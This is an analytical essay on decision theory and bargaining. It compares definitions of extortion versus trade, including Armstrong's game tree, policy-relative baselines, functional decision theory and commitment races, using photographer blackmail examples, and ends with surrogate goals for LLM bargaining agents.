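For two players, the calculation averages the results of each player moving first. The first player assumes that the second will respond selfishly, and pays just enough to get a response that is better for them jointly. The second player can then propose the best joint plan and keep the remaining gain, as long as the first gets at least as much as before.

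In the simplest case, Bob can act and Alice can only pay him. If Bob's favourite action is worth $41 to him, Alice pays him enough that he ends up with $41.01 if he does what is best for them jointly. The owner of the button gets a cent, since he doesn't mind leaving it alone. If pressing it is worth a cent to him, he gets about two cents instead of $500.

The table gives the price of silence under each solution, rounding off the extra cent. It includes the case SOUGHT, in which the photographer spent 25 on getting his picture because subjects pay for silence.

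| Solution | SALE | COSTLY | SOUGHT, once he has the picture | SOUGHT, before he gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | 60 | 47.50 | 60 | 47.50 |
| Self-interested fallback, gain split evenly | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| ROSE value | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

In SALE, the ROSE price is what the magazine would pay, and Mitchell Berman thought the state could cap the price at that amount. The SOUGHT columns differ because the seller wouldn't have spent 25 to earn 20 if he couldn't sell his silence. Schelling's and Elhauge's tests disagreed about that case for the same reason.

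The ROSE value doesn't stop every threat. A player who can punish some of the other's responses and spare those that suit him can still profit, though his profit depends on what he gains from the threat, not on how much it would hurt. In bargaining games, making a breakdown worse often doesn't change the agreement. If two people have settled on a ROSE agreement and then learn that sharks will eat them if they disagree, they can keep the same agreement, unless one side's willingness to walk away had been limiting the other's demands. Under Nash's rule, by contrast, a worse breakdown was enough to change the charity's project.

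Another commenter objected by describing a baker who has already baked some bread and will throw it away if Alice doesn't buy it. The bread is no use to him, so the ROSE value gives him one cent for it, and the commenter asked how an honest baker could make a profit that way. The commenter's partial answer was that the baker can phone Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, she can commit to paying $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want the bread, she can promise to pay $2.02 when she does. This covers the baker's costs, but he still makes only a cent on average, however much she wants the bread.

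This is a problem for more than the ROSE value. Suppose Alice is hungry enough to value the bread at $1,000:

| | Owner's payoff | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Baker hands over the bread | 0 | 1,000 |
| Baker throws it away | 0 | 0 |
| Owner leaves the button alone | 0 | 0 |
| Owner presses it | 0 | −1,000 |

If we subtract 1,000 from Alice's payoffs in the baker's game, we get the button game. Most bargaining solutions ignore such constants, because it shouldn't matter whether Alice has an extra $1,000 in a drawer at home. So they must treat the baker and the owner of the button alike. The CoCo value gives each of them $500, and the ROSE value gives each a cent. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise observes that extortion has the payoff structure of bargaining over gains from trade if we measure the gains from the worst case.

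The ROSE value gives sellers a normal profit if the rules of the game prevent anything from changing hands until both sides accept a price. A widget worth $5 to its owner and $13 to a buyer then sells for $9. But somebody has to decide that those rules apply to the bread and not to the button, and the obvious reason is that the baker is entitled to keep his bread, while nobody is entitled to press the button.

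## How decision theorists separate extortion from trade

If payoffs alone can't distinguish the honest baker from the owner of the button, anyone designing an agent has a practical problem. An agent that pays everyone who threatens it will attract threats, but one that refuses every demand for payment will never buy bread.

Much of the debate has taken place on the forum LessWrong, where writers often call any such threat "blackmail", even when no secret is involved. In *Blackmail / Extortion*, the forum's index page on the subject, Ravid and Raemon use "blackmail" only for threats to reveal information, and "extortion" for any threat made to get something from the person threatened.

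### Armstrong's game tree

In 2016 the researcher Stuart Armstrong described extortion as a short game. The extorter can leave things alone, which leads to the default, or he can make a threat. If he makes one, the victim surrenders or resists. If she resists, he carries out the threat or backs down. Armstrong's conditions for extortion are:

- The extorter likes surrender best of all the outcomes.
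- The victim likes surrender less than the default.
- The extorter likes carrying out the threat less than backing down, and less than the default.
- The victim likes the carried-out threat less than the default.

Armstrong uses the last condition to separate extortion from haggling. People who haggle are always threatening to walk away, but walking away normally leaves the other side no worse off than if the two had never met.

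The COSTLY photographer meets all four conditions if the default is that he keeps the picture to himself. He gets 30 if the subject pays, 0 if he leaves her alone or backs down, and −5 if he publishes. Her payoffs in the same cases are −30, 0 and −100.

The SALE photographer, who can get 20 from a magazine, isn't an extorter whether the default is publication or silence, so we can classify him without settling which it is. If the default is publication, the subject would rather pay than have the photographer publish. If the default is silence, the third condition fails, because the photographer would rather publish than keep quiet.

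The tree does worse with the photographer in SOUGHT, who spent 25 on his picture only because subjects pay for silence. Once he has the picture, publishing would leave him at −5 and backing down would leave him at −25, so he would rather publish. The third condition therefore excludes him, although his subject would have been safe if he had stayed at home. One repair is to compare carrying out the threat only with the default, which for him is 0.

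None of these conditions concerns fairness. Armstrong points out that people can extort fair treatment, and that many of the civil rights movement's boycotts would count as extortion on some views of the default.

### Moving the default

Armstrong doubts that people can agree on the default in real disputes. Suppose one person has food, another has water, and both will die unless they trade. If death is the default, demanding nearly all the food for a little water is an offer, since even a terrible trade is better than dying. But neither wants to die, and Armstrong asks whether something that will never realistically happen can be a default. If the default is instead a trade that keeps both alive, the demand looks much more like extortion. But many different trades would keep them alive, so this default doesn't settle the terms.

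Negotiators also try to move the default in their own favour. In one of Armstrong's examples, a negotiator says he is happy with the terms but may not be able to control his army when it arrives. If his listener believes him, the attack is the default, and the listener trades a concession for his help in preventing it. In a pay dispute, a union may say that the default is the company's long-standing policy of decent pay. The managers may reply that the default is a profitable company, which in a declining industry means lower pay.

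In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be no nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviets thought that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Armstrong adds that once Soviet ships were sailing towards the American blockade, the default seemed to be nuclear war, and practically nothing counts as extortion when compared with that default.

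He concludes that having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust to it. This is sensible advice for people writing rules in advance, but it doesn't help much in a crisis where each side already has its own default.

One reply to Armstrong suggested treating defaults as property rights and assigning them so that people don't have to negotiate just to correct a bad assignment. On this view, the Soviet Union should have had no right to put missiles in Cuba, because negotiations were clearly going to lead to their removal. Others replied that this outcome was not clear beforehand, especially given the missiles in Turkey.

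### Nesov's doubt

Vladimir Nesov had already questioned whether the default should matter at all, in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010). He begins with the ordinary idea that people compare plans with doing nothing. A blackmailer gives his target two options that are both worse for her than the default, one of which is better for him. In a trade, the options are better for her than the default.

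Nesov describes the default both as doing nothing and as what happens if the blackmailer decides not to blackmail. These are the same for the COSTLY photographer but not for the SALE photographer. Doing nothing would leave the SALE photographer's picture in a drawer, but without a deal he would sell it to the magazine.

Nesov's main puzzle is that once the demand has arrived, the target knows the default won't happen, so it is strange for the default to affect her choice between the two outcomes still possible. But if she ignores the default, she can't distinguish someone who refrains from harming her from someone who does her good. Nesov's example is "a charitable gift of not blowing up your car."

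He hypothesizes that "blackmail" is a feeling rather than a simple property of the situation. People feel it when their minds have worked out, by some process they don't understand, that they shouldn't cooperate. If so, "don't respond to blackmail" is not very useful advice, because it leaves the hard part, deciding what counts as blackmail, to intuition.

Nesov tentatively suggests defining the default as the course on which an agent spends fewer of the resources it controls. That would fit the COSTLY photographer, since publishing costs him money, but not a case from the comments in which a man who enjoys blowing up cars demands $10,000 to leave one alone. The commenter considers this blackmail even though the man would prefer to blow up the car.

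Another commenter gave a better answer to the puzzle. If a woman tends to pay blackmailers, people will spend their time digging up dirt on her, whereas if she tends to trade, they will spend it acquiring things she might want to buy. She wants traders to choose her and threateners to choose someone else. So the default can matter even after she has lost it, because how she responds to demands affects how likely she is to receive them.

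### Being known to refuse

A reply to Armstrong turned this idea into a definition. A demand is extortion if its target is better off when others know she won't respond to it, and trade if she is better off when they know she will.

In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If she knows that Bob pays, he ends up with $9,000. If she knows that he refuses, and she cares only about her own money, she has no reason to threaten him, and he keeps his $10,000. Her demand is extortion because Bob ends up with less if she knows that he pays than if she knows that he refuses.

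In the notation used so far, the baseline n becomes what the target would get if others knew that she refuses demands of this kind. For the photographers' subject, the comparison is:

| Case | Known to pay (a) | Known to refuse (n) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALE | −30 | −100 | Trade |
| COSTLY | −30 | 0 | Extortion |
| SOUGHT | −30 | 0 | Extortion |

Elhauge's legal test gives the same verdicts, though its baseline is a situation where nobody could make a threat, rather than one where the target is known to refuse.

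Armstrong's thread also contains the objection that such a counterfactual is just another name for the default. The reply was that the definition concerns what would have happened if the target's behaviour, or other people's beliefs about it, had been different, not what would have happened if the extorter had decided against making his demand.

In one of Armstrong's variations on the photographer example, the photographers don't set out to catch adulterous couples, but only those who work where such couples meet can make a profit, and the rest change jobs. If we remove one photographer's demand, he still has his picture. But if couples were known never to pay, the remaining photographers would lose the income that keeps them in business, and there would be fewer pictures. Their demands can therefore be extortion even though none of them planned it.

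The definition also applies when nobody states a threat or a default. In what LessWrong writers call implicit extortion, a manipulator harms the target whenever it fails to do what he wants. Suppose he wants $100 each time, and each punishment costs him $500 and the target $150. The target is a program that learns by trial and error, and it tries refusing one time in ten. Over ten occasions he collects $900 and spends $500, for a profit of $400, while the program learns that paying costs less than refusing. This fits the definition because the program would be better off if the manipulator knew that it would never learn to pay.

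One commenter argued that carrying an umbrella is the same kind of decision, because rain "threatens" to make people wet. But as someone pointed out in reply, whether it rains doesn't depend on how anyone would respond to it.

### Deterrence and middlemen

The definition covers some demands that few people would call extortion. In one LessWrong discussion, a woman who has been doing all the chores tells her flatmate that she will stop unless he does his share. He would have been better off if she had known all along that he would never do any chores. In another example, a negotiator tells a kidnapper that he will be killed if he kills the hostage. The kidnapper would be in a stronger position if everyone knew that such threats didn't affect him. Even a woman who would kick and shout at a thief is making an implicit demand, and the thief would do better if she knew that kicking wouldn't stop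 him.

The person defending the definition replied that the woman doing the chores might stop anyway, because she might prefer a messy flat to an unfair one. This could be true of her, but it doesn't apply to the thief example. The commenter who proposed the purse example thought the difference was that the purse's owner is protecting something she has a right to keep, which brings back a moral baseline.

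I think it is better to accept these verdicts and stop treating "extortion" in this sense as an accusation. Under the definition, a demand is extortion if its target would gain by being known to refuse it. A kidnapper would gain by being known to ignore the police, but that is no reason for the police to stop threatening him.

Middlemen are another awkward case. In a comic story by Armstrong, a countess owns one of a god's two winged sandals, and a baron plans to buy the other from a shop and sell it to her at an inflated price. If he knew that she never bought from resellers, he would leave it in the shop and she could buy it there. His demand is therefore extortion, as a ticket tout's often would be. But if the shop was about to give the sandal away and she would never have found it, he would be doing her a service.

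### What the threat costs, and why it hurts

Other definitions focus on the threatener. In a 2024 LessWrong discussion, a commenter proposed that a statement is a threat only if carrying it out would leave the speaker worse off than if he had never made it. Otherwise it is a promise to do what is in his interest anyway. By this definition, the photographer makes a threat in COSTLY but not in SALE.

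Another definition, which some readers attribute to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a threat is a plan to lower someone's utility on purpose. A critic asked what "on purpose" could mean for a computer program, since its code "just does stuff." The suggested answer was that the program does the act only because the other agent dislikes it. Building a road through someone's house because that is the quickest route doesn't meet this definition, but choosing the route only because the owner would hate it does.

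This definition also distinguishes the two photographers. If the subject didn't mind publication, the SALE photographer would still sell his picture, but the COSTLY photographer would have no reason to threaten to publish. Unlike the other definitions, this one depends on a counterfactual about what the target wants.

### The mortgage

The commenter who proposed the cost definition worried that people who learn to ignore threats would also ignore "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house." Suppose a borrower owes £100,000 and the bank could recover £90,000 by selling the house. If she stops paying, repossession leaves the bank £90,000 better off than letting her stay for free, so on the cost definition the bank isn't threatening her. Nor is it trying to lower her utility, since it would want the house even if she didn't mind losing it.

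But this use of the cost definition starts the comparison after the bank has made the loan. A bank that could never repossess a house probably wouldn't have lent the money, and would still have its £100,000. Repossession leaves the bank £10,000 worse off than that, so the statement is a threat. We can't solve the problem by always starting later, because the SOUGHT photographer counts as a threatener only if we start before he spends money on the picture.

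The definition based on being known to refuse works better for mortgages. If we start before the loan, a borrower known never to repay doesn't get one, and she presumably wanted it. If we start afterwards, she loses the house. Being known to refuse leaves her worse off either way, so a mortgage is trade. The starting point matters only if the bank would lose money by repossessing and evicts people just to keep other borrowers paying. In that case the earlier starting point seems right, because she got the loan by promising to repay it.

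### The unfair split

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money and decides after seeing the offer will take $1. A proposer will usually offer $5 to a responder known to reject anything less.

Yudkowsky's strategy is to reject unfair offers some of the time. If the proposer offers $4 and would keep $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer can expect slightly less than $5. If the offer is $1, the probability is slightly below 5/9. The proposer gains nothing by being unfair, and the two players still reach a deal more often than if the responder rejected every unfair offer.

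A critic pointed out that the responder rejects $1 only to punish the proposer, which seems to make the rejection a threat by Yudkowsky's own definition. The rejection is also a threat under the cost definition, because the responder gives up $1 to carry it out.

The definition based on being known to refuse has a different problem, because it lets each player accuse the other of extortion. The responder is better off if the proposer knows that she refuses $1, so the low offer is extortion. But the proposer is better off if the responder knows that he will offer $1 whatever she does, because she will then take the $1 and leave him $9. So her policy of rejecting low offers is extortion too. If both follow the rule "never give in to extortion", he offers $1, she rejects it, and neither gets anything.

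Armstrong's tree can avoid this, but only if the players agree on a default. If the default is an even split, the low offer is extortion and the responder's insistence on $5 isn't. If the default is nothing for either player, neither is extortion. If the default is $9 for the proposer, the responder's insistence on $5 is extortion. Choosing the even split gives the verdict Yudkowsky needs, but that choice relies on a view about fairness.

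The table compares the definitions, starting the mortgage case after the loan. "Doing nothing" refers to the ordinary idea with which Nesov began.

| Definition | What it compares the threat with | SALE | COSTLY | Mortgage | Rejecting $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's tree | An agreed default | Trade | Extortion | Trade | Depends on the default |
| Doing nothing | The proposer doing nothing | Extortion | Extortion | Extortion | Trade |
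| Known to refuse | The target being known to refuse | Trade | Extortion | Trade | Extortion |
| Cost to the threatener | Never making the threat | Trade | Extortion | Trade | Extortion |
| Lowering utility on purpose | The target not minding | Trade | Extortion | Trade | Extortion |

Armstrong's tree and the doing-nothing test require a default for the target, while the cost definition requires one for the threatener. Only the remaining definition replaces the default with a counterfactual about the target's policy, by considering what would happen if the target were known to refuse.

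### Known by whom, and to refuse what?

That counterfactual is less precise than it looks. In one example from LessWrong, a man agrees to build a car for £100, but the contract doesn't specify the colour. Black paint costs £1 and green costs £150. He says he will paint the car green, which the buyer dislikes, unless she pays another £10. One commenter called this blackmail because the builder would have no reason to use green paint if the buyer were a rock. Someone replied by asking what would follow if she were an automated rock that answered every such announcement by offering £10. To apply the test, we have to decide what counts as "not responding", which is rather like choosing a default.

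In a similar exchange after Nesov's post, a commenter suggested asking what the other person would do if he thought the target couldn't respond to incentives. By this test, someone who would then rescue a drowning child for free is blackmailing the target if he demands $1,000 for the rescue. But a target that doesn't respond to incentives still does something by default, and another commenter pointed out that it might give away $1,000.

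We also have to decide which demands the subject is known to refuse. Suppose she can't tell the SALE and COSTLY photographers apart, and a fraction s of the people who hold pictures of her have a magazine waiting. If she is known to refuse all of them, she loses 100 × s per picture on average. If she is known to pay, she loses 30. Refusing is better when s is below 0.3. So the same demand can be extortion if we group it with all photographers' demands, and trade if we group it only with demands from photographers who would publish anyway.

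The incentives in extortion also depend on who else is watching. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, a later post by Armstrong, compares one extorter facing many possible victims with one victim facing many possible extorters. The lone victim has a reason to resist, even if that means great losses, because giving in would encourage the other extorters. The lone extorter has a reason to punish someone who refuses, because his other victims will hear about it.

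*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a question posted by the LessWrong user CronoDAS, uses this kind of extorter to challenge Yudkowsky's argument that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock. In the game, each player can cooperate, defect or "nuke", which gives both players −100. One player plans to defect and threatens to nuke the other unless she cooperates. Yudkowsky argues that nobody would have a reason to nuke a rock that always defects, so the threatened player shouldn't be easier to exploit than a rock. CronoDAS replies that an extorter might nuke the occasional rock to convince his other victims that becoming a rock won't save them.

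Yudkowsky had allowed for agents who accept a loss in order to punish particular ways of making decisions. Such an agent is a problem for the definition based on being known to refuse. A target known to refuse him gets −100, which is worse than giving in, so his demand counts as trade. We could instead ask what would happen if *all* his targets were known to refuse. He would then have nobody left to frighten, so his demand would be extortion again. That label seems right, but it doesn't give a single target a reason to refuse, because she can't make the others refuse with her.

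## Which acausal demands to refuse under each baseline

In most of the cases so far, the target hears the demand, but nobody states an acausal demand. Suppose the photographer and his subject can't communicate, but each understands the other well. He will publish her picture unless he predicts that she will give up 30 for something he values, such as a charity he supports. She can work out this policy. He never finds out whether she gave the money, so he acts only on his prediction.

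The three photographers have the same payoffs as before. The one in SALE has a magazine ready to buy the picture, the one in COSTLY would lose 5 by publishing, and the one in SOUGHT spent 25 to get the picture only because subjects pay for silence.

### Why there is no "before"

Most ways of setting a baseline start from the moment when someone makes a proposal. The baseline is what the recipient had just before that moment, or what would have happened if the proposer had said nothing. This photographer says nothing, and his demand consists entirely of his policy. To work out what would happen without the demand, we therefore have to decide which other policy he would have.

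The shopkeeper could at least look up how often the gang broke windows, but two parties who have never dealt with each other have no such record. The subject's expectations are no better as a guide, because she expected nothing in particular of the photographer until she discovered the demand by thinking about him, and he might have made his prediction before she was born.

The baseline therefore has to be a counterfactual about policies. We can change the photographer's policy and ask what he would do if no deal were possible, or change the subject's policy and ask what the photographer would do if he predicted that she refuses demands like this one. The second question gives the policy-relative baseline, which is used in the test of being known to refuse.

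### Setting the policy-relative baseline

We can work it out in five steps:

1. Give the target a policy of refusing demands of this kind.
2. Work out what a demander who predicts this would do, starting from his earliest choice that depends on the prediction.
3. Record how the target fares. This is n.
4. Repeat the exercise with a policy of paying, which gives a.
5. Compare the two. If n is higher than a, the demand is extortion and she should be someone who refuses it. If a is higher, she should be someone who pays.

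In SOUGHT, whether the demand is an offer or extortion depends on the starting point in step 2. Once the photographer has the picture, he will sell it to the magazine if the subject doesn't pay, so from that point his demand is an offer (a > b = n). But his earliest choice that depends on her policy is whether to get the picture at all. If he predicts that she will refuse, he stays at home and she loses nothing. Starting from that choice, her baseline is 0 and the same demand is extortion (n > a > b).

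Soares and Fallenstein call this way of choosing "policy selection." The agent picks the best policy and follows it even when it would prefer to do something else in its actual situation. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless because it chooses its policy before considering what it has observed.

Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects. Such an agent would never pay a purely acausal demand, because a gift to charity has no effect on a photographer who has already made his prediction. The agent does worse when it can still prevent the harm by paying. In Soares and Fallenstein's variation on their story about the researcher who threatens to crash the market, the researcher has an old copy of the agent's code, and the agent can rewrite itself so that it never pays. A causal decision theorist turns down the rewrite,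 reasoning that the researcher's prediction comes from the old copy, which nothing it does now can affect. It might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite, since it expects the demand either way and would rather lose $100 million by paying than $150 million by refusing.

This reasoning overlooks that the old copy will face the same choice and reason in the same way. So when we change the target's policy in step 1, we have to change it everywhere that someone is running or predicting her decision procedure. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) generalizes this into a theory in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet has a method for working out from evidence what depends on that output, and calls this perhaps the theory's largest open problem. It is also a problem for step 2, because we know how the photographers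 would respond only because the example stipulates it.

An agent can also go wrong by overestimating the connection between its choice and the world. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had done. In another case from Soares and Fallenstein, a share-trading agent thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher asks the agent for $100 million only if there is no scandal and it will pay, or if there is a scandal and it will refuse. Once the agent receives the request, paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, so evidential decision theory tells it to pay.

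The researcher isn't proposing to harm the agent, so it is hard to call this a threat on most baselines. Comparing policies still favours refusing. An agent that refuses has a 0.4 per cent chance of losing $150 million to the scandal, an average loss of $0.6 million. An agent that pays has the same risk and also hands over $100 million in the other 99.6 per cent of cases, for an average loss of $100.2 million.

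### The photographers under five baselines

In the table, each photographer predicts perfectly, and the subject knows which one she is dealing with. The first row uses her position while the picture is unpublished as the nearest substitute for her position before the proposal. The last column gives her total loss over the three cases if she refuses every threat and accepts every offer.

| Baseline | SALE | COSTLY | SOUGHT | Total loss |
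|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture still unpublished | Threat | Threat | Threat | 100 |
| What he would do now if no deal were possible | Offer | Threat | Offer | 60 |
| What he owes her, if she has a right to privacy | Threat | Threat | Threat | 100 |
| What he owes her, if she has no such right | Offer | Offer | Offer | 90 |
| What he would do if he predicted that she refuses | Offer | Threat | Threat | 30 |

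If the subject refuses everyone, she loses 100 because the SALE photographer publishes. If she looks only at what each photographer would do now, she pays 30 in SALE and another 30 in SOUGHT. If she uses the policy-relative baseline in the last row, she pays only in SALE.

That row is guaranteed to have the smallest loss because we classified each demand by asking which policy would leave her better off. She can't call a demand extortion in this sense until she has worked out whether to pay it. Zimmerman made a similar complaint about moral baselines. The policy-relative baseline is still useful for identifying what she needs to find out, which is how the photographer would respond to a refuser. Under the other baselines, she would look at his present incentives or his duties, and she could know both without knowing how he would respond.

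### Demanders who make mistakes

Real predictors are sometimes wrong. Suppose the COSTLY photographer predicts the subject's policy correctly with probability r, whichever policy she has. He threatens only people he expects to pay, and he always publishes if they refuse.

If she is a refuser, he mistakes her for a payer with probability 1 − r and then publishes, so her expected payoff is −100(1 − r). If she is a payer, he recognises this with probability r and collects his 30, so her expected payoff is −30r. Refusing is better when

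100(1 − r) < 30r,

which means that r must be above 100/130, or about 0.77. Against a photographer who is right 90 per cent of the time, a refuser loses 10 on average and a payer loses 27. At 70 per cent, a refuser loses 30 and a payer only 21.

More generally, if the demand is for d and the threatened harm is L, refusing is better when r is above L/(L + d). The required accuracy varies a good deal between examples:

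| Case | Demand | Harm | Refusing is better if accuracy exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent threatened with a market crash | $100 million | $150 million | 60% |
| COSTLY photographer | 30 | 100 | 77% |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1 million | 99.9% |

The last case comes from *Functional Decision Theory*. A blackmailer has a program that will publish something incriminating about both herself and her target, at a cost of $1 million each, unless the target wires her $1,000 within a day. She runs it only if she predicts payment. The paper recommends refusing even after the letter has arrived, a conclusion it admits is odd. It argues that a target who would pay loses $1,000, whereas one who would refuse probably never gets the letter.

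The paper's own calculation assumes that the blackmailer errs only by mistaking refusers for payers. If she does this 0.09 per cent of the time, a refuser loses $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 demanded. Above 0.1 per cent, it is better to pay. (The paper gives 0.011 per cent as an error rate at which the target should pay, presumably a slip for 0.11.) On the same assumption, the photographer's subject should refuse unless the photographer mistakes refusers for payers more than 30 per cent of the time. Thirty per cent is also her critical risk in Ellsberg's model of blackmail.

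Small demands are therefore the hardest to refuse. A photographer who is right nine times in ten can't get 30 from a subject who reasons this way, but he can get 11, because she would lose 9.9 on average by paying and 10 by refusing.

Because he makes mistakes, what happens to refusers also depends on whether other people pay. At the 77 per cent threshold, he profits from threatening predicted payers as long as more than about one subject in 21 pays. A few payers are therefore enough to keep the threats profitable, and he will sometimes publish pictures of people who would never have paid. If nobody paid, he would lose 5 on each threat and have no reason to make any.

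### Demanders who cannot tell their targets apart

The SOUGHT photographer may know how subjects behave in general without being able to predict any particular one. Let q be the share who pay. He gets 30 from each of them and 20 from the magazine for each of the others, so a picture that costs him 25 is worth getting when

30q + 20(1 − q) > 25,

which means that q must be above one half.

If fewer than half of the subjects pay, the photographer stays at home and nobody loses anything. If more than half pay, he photographs everyone, and refusers lose 100 while payers lose 30. One subject's policy will almost never change which of these happens, so if she considers only her own policy, she almost always does at least as well by paying. But if all the subjects reason this way, they each lose 30, when they could have kept him at home by refusing.

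Functional decision theory gives them a way out if enough of them make the decision in the same way. In the paper's voting example, an agent can spend $1,000 to reach a polling booth and will receive $1 million if she and nine others all vote. Ten causal decision theorists would probably stay at home, since none of them expects the other nine to turn up. Ten functional decision theorists would recognise that they are all reasoning alike, and would vote.

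Suppose a share c of the photographer's subjects decide as she does, and 80 per cent of the rest always pay. If her group refuses, q is 0.8(1 − c), which is below one half when c is above 0.375. She should refuse if her group is larger than that and pay if it is smaller. So the same demand is extortion for a large group of similar reasoners and an offer for someone on her own.

People may overestimate the size of such groups. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), points out that two agents can accept the same decision theory and still decide differently. They might model the problem differently or notice different evidence about other agents.

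The same condition determines whether refusing is better with either photographer. Let x be the chance that a refuser faces the threat, and y the chance that a payer does. Refusing is better when 100x < 30y, so refusing must reduce the subject's chance of facing the threat by more than 70 per cent. A perfect predictor in COSTLY never threatens refusers, so x is 0. When most subjects pay and the SOUGHT photographer can't tell payers from refusers, x and y are both 1.

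### Agents shaped to carry out the threat

Suppose the COSTLY photographer replaces himself with a program designed to want the picture published as much as if a magazine were paying it 20. The program would publish even if no deal were possible. If we consider only its own preferences, it is in the same position as the SALE photographer, and its demand is an offer.

But the photographer gave it those preferences because subjects pay. If he had predicted that they would refuse, he wouldn't have built the program, because one that published at his expense would have been no use to him. The policy-relative baseline is therefore 0 when we start from his decision to build it. His investment is much like the SOUGHT photographer's, except that he invested in a preference for publishing rather than in a picture. In the LessWrong discussion that produced the cost definition of a threat, a commenter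 said that acting in one's own interest isn't a threat unless someone shaped that interest to influence the target, as the photographer did here.

The exception is hard to apply when the target can't see where a demander's preferences came from. If she pays only those who always wanted to publish, builders have a reason to disguise their programs, and she may then have to treat all demanders alike. Suppose that for each demander who always wanted to publish, there are m programs built to exploit payers. Paying them all costs her 30(1 + m). Refusing them all costs her 100, provided that the builders predict this and build nothing. Paying is therefore cheaper with two such programs (90) but not with three (120).

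Preferences can also come from a process that nobody designed. A man may enjoy revenge because his ancestors' enemies gave in to vengeful people. If those enemies had always refused, he might have been milder, but they decided long ago. His target today can't make him milder by refusing, unless their decisions depended on the same reasoning as hers. For her, x and y are equal, and refusing just exposes her to his revenge. The baseline should go back only as far as the last choice that depended on a prediction of her or of people who decide as she does. This includes the choice made by the program's builder but usually excludes evolution.

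### Whose commitment comes first

The policy-relative baseline fixes the target's policy and lets the demander respond to it, but we could equally well fix the demander's policy and let the target respond. Suppose the photographer in COSTLY threatens everyone, whatever he predicts, and always publishes if they refuse. The subject then loses 100 by refusing and 30 by paying, so the photographer's demand is an offer under this second baseline.

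Each side wants the other to be the one who adapts. The table gives her payoff first and his second:

| | He threatens only predicted payers | He threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses everyone | 0, 0 | −100, −5 |
| She pays only those who threaten everyone | 0, 0 | −30, +30 |

He does best by leaving her alone if he can see that she refuses everyone, and she does best by paying if she can see that he threatens everyone. If both commit themselves without seeing the other's choice, she loses 100 and he loses 5. He gains on average by threatening everyone if there is more than a one-in-seven chance that she will give in, because he gains 30 if she does and loses only 5 if she doesn't.

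*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how such a situation can turn into a race. An agent that cares only about consequences will give in to a commitment it learns about before making its own, so each agent has a reason to commit early, before it has thought carefully. "Early" refers to how much each agent has learned about the other, not to clock time, so an agent can lose the race just by thinking about its opponent and realising that the opponent is committed.

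Updateless agents may not avoid the race, even though they can always act on the policy that they would have wanted to commit to earlier. DiGiovanni accepts that this prevents some foolish commitments, such as one made by an agent that had overlooked a fair compromise. But if both agents refuse to let their demands depend on each other's, they are in effect playing Chicken, with each choosing whether to swerve before seeing what the other does. An agent that expects its opponent to swerve will drive straight on, and the two may have different expectations. DiGiovanni adds that an agent that refuses to adapt to its opponent's policy can't assume that the opponent will adapt to its own.

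A commenter replied that an agent might read its opponent's code, see that the opponent rejects high demands, and ask for less. DiGiovanni answered that an agent committed to a high demand could likewise expect its opponent to read its code and give in. DiGiovanni still thinks highly capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects only to the arguments that treat this as nearly certain.

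Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, describes the difficulty as a trade-off in which learning about an oncoming driver helps a driver avoid a crash but also makes him easier to exploit. If he watches the other car and swerves when necessary, he will never crash, but anyone who knows this can make him swerve. If he decides in advance to ignore the other car, nobody can manipulate him, but he may hit someone who made the same decision.

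Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this misdescribes updateless agents, who have no reason to avoid information because they learn whatever they can and respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed but replied that the earlier self still has to decide which later actions should depend on which information. The best decision depends on its beliefs about other agents, so two updateless agents who start with different beliefs can still conflict.

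Soto also questions whether greater intelligence would solve the problem. As a machine gets better at Go, it beats humans more easily but not copies of itself, because they improve too. Agents that get better at finding compromises may also get better at extracting a little more from each other.

Yudkowsky had earlier suggested, in reply to Kokotajlo, that a sensible agent would treat a committed opponent like someone proposing an unfair split in the ultimatum game, and give in just rarely enough to make the commitment unprofitable. In COSTLY, the subject could pay slightly less than one time in seven, because at exactly one in seven the photographer breaks even. That removes his reason to threaten her, but if he threatens her anyway, she loses about 90 on average, not much less than 100. Yudkowsky later agreed that commitment races involve a structural problem he doesn't know how to solve,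 and said he had only been describing what a solution should look like.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an agent can resist acausal influence by not simulating its opponent until it has made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still claims that the proposal can stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

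These arguments don't show that the subject should pay. If the photographer can predict her well and she knows little about him, only his policy can depend on the other's, so the policy-relative baseline is the right one. The arguments weaken the case for that baseline more when an acausal demand requires each side to model the other, because neither policy is then obviously the fixed one.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the harm done when neither side gives way, rather than decide which side should. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells the AI agent that bargains for him to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the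 same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob is unharmed.

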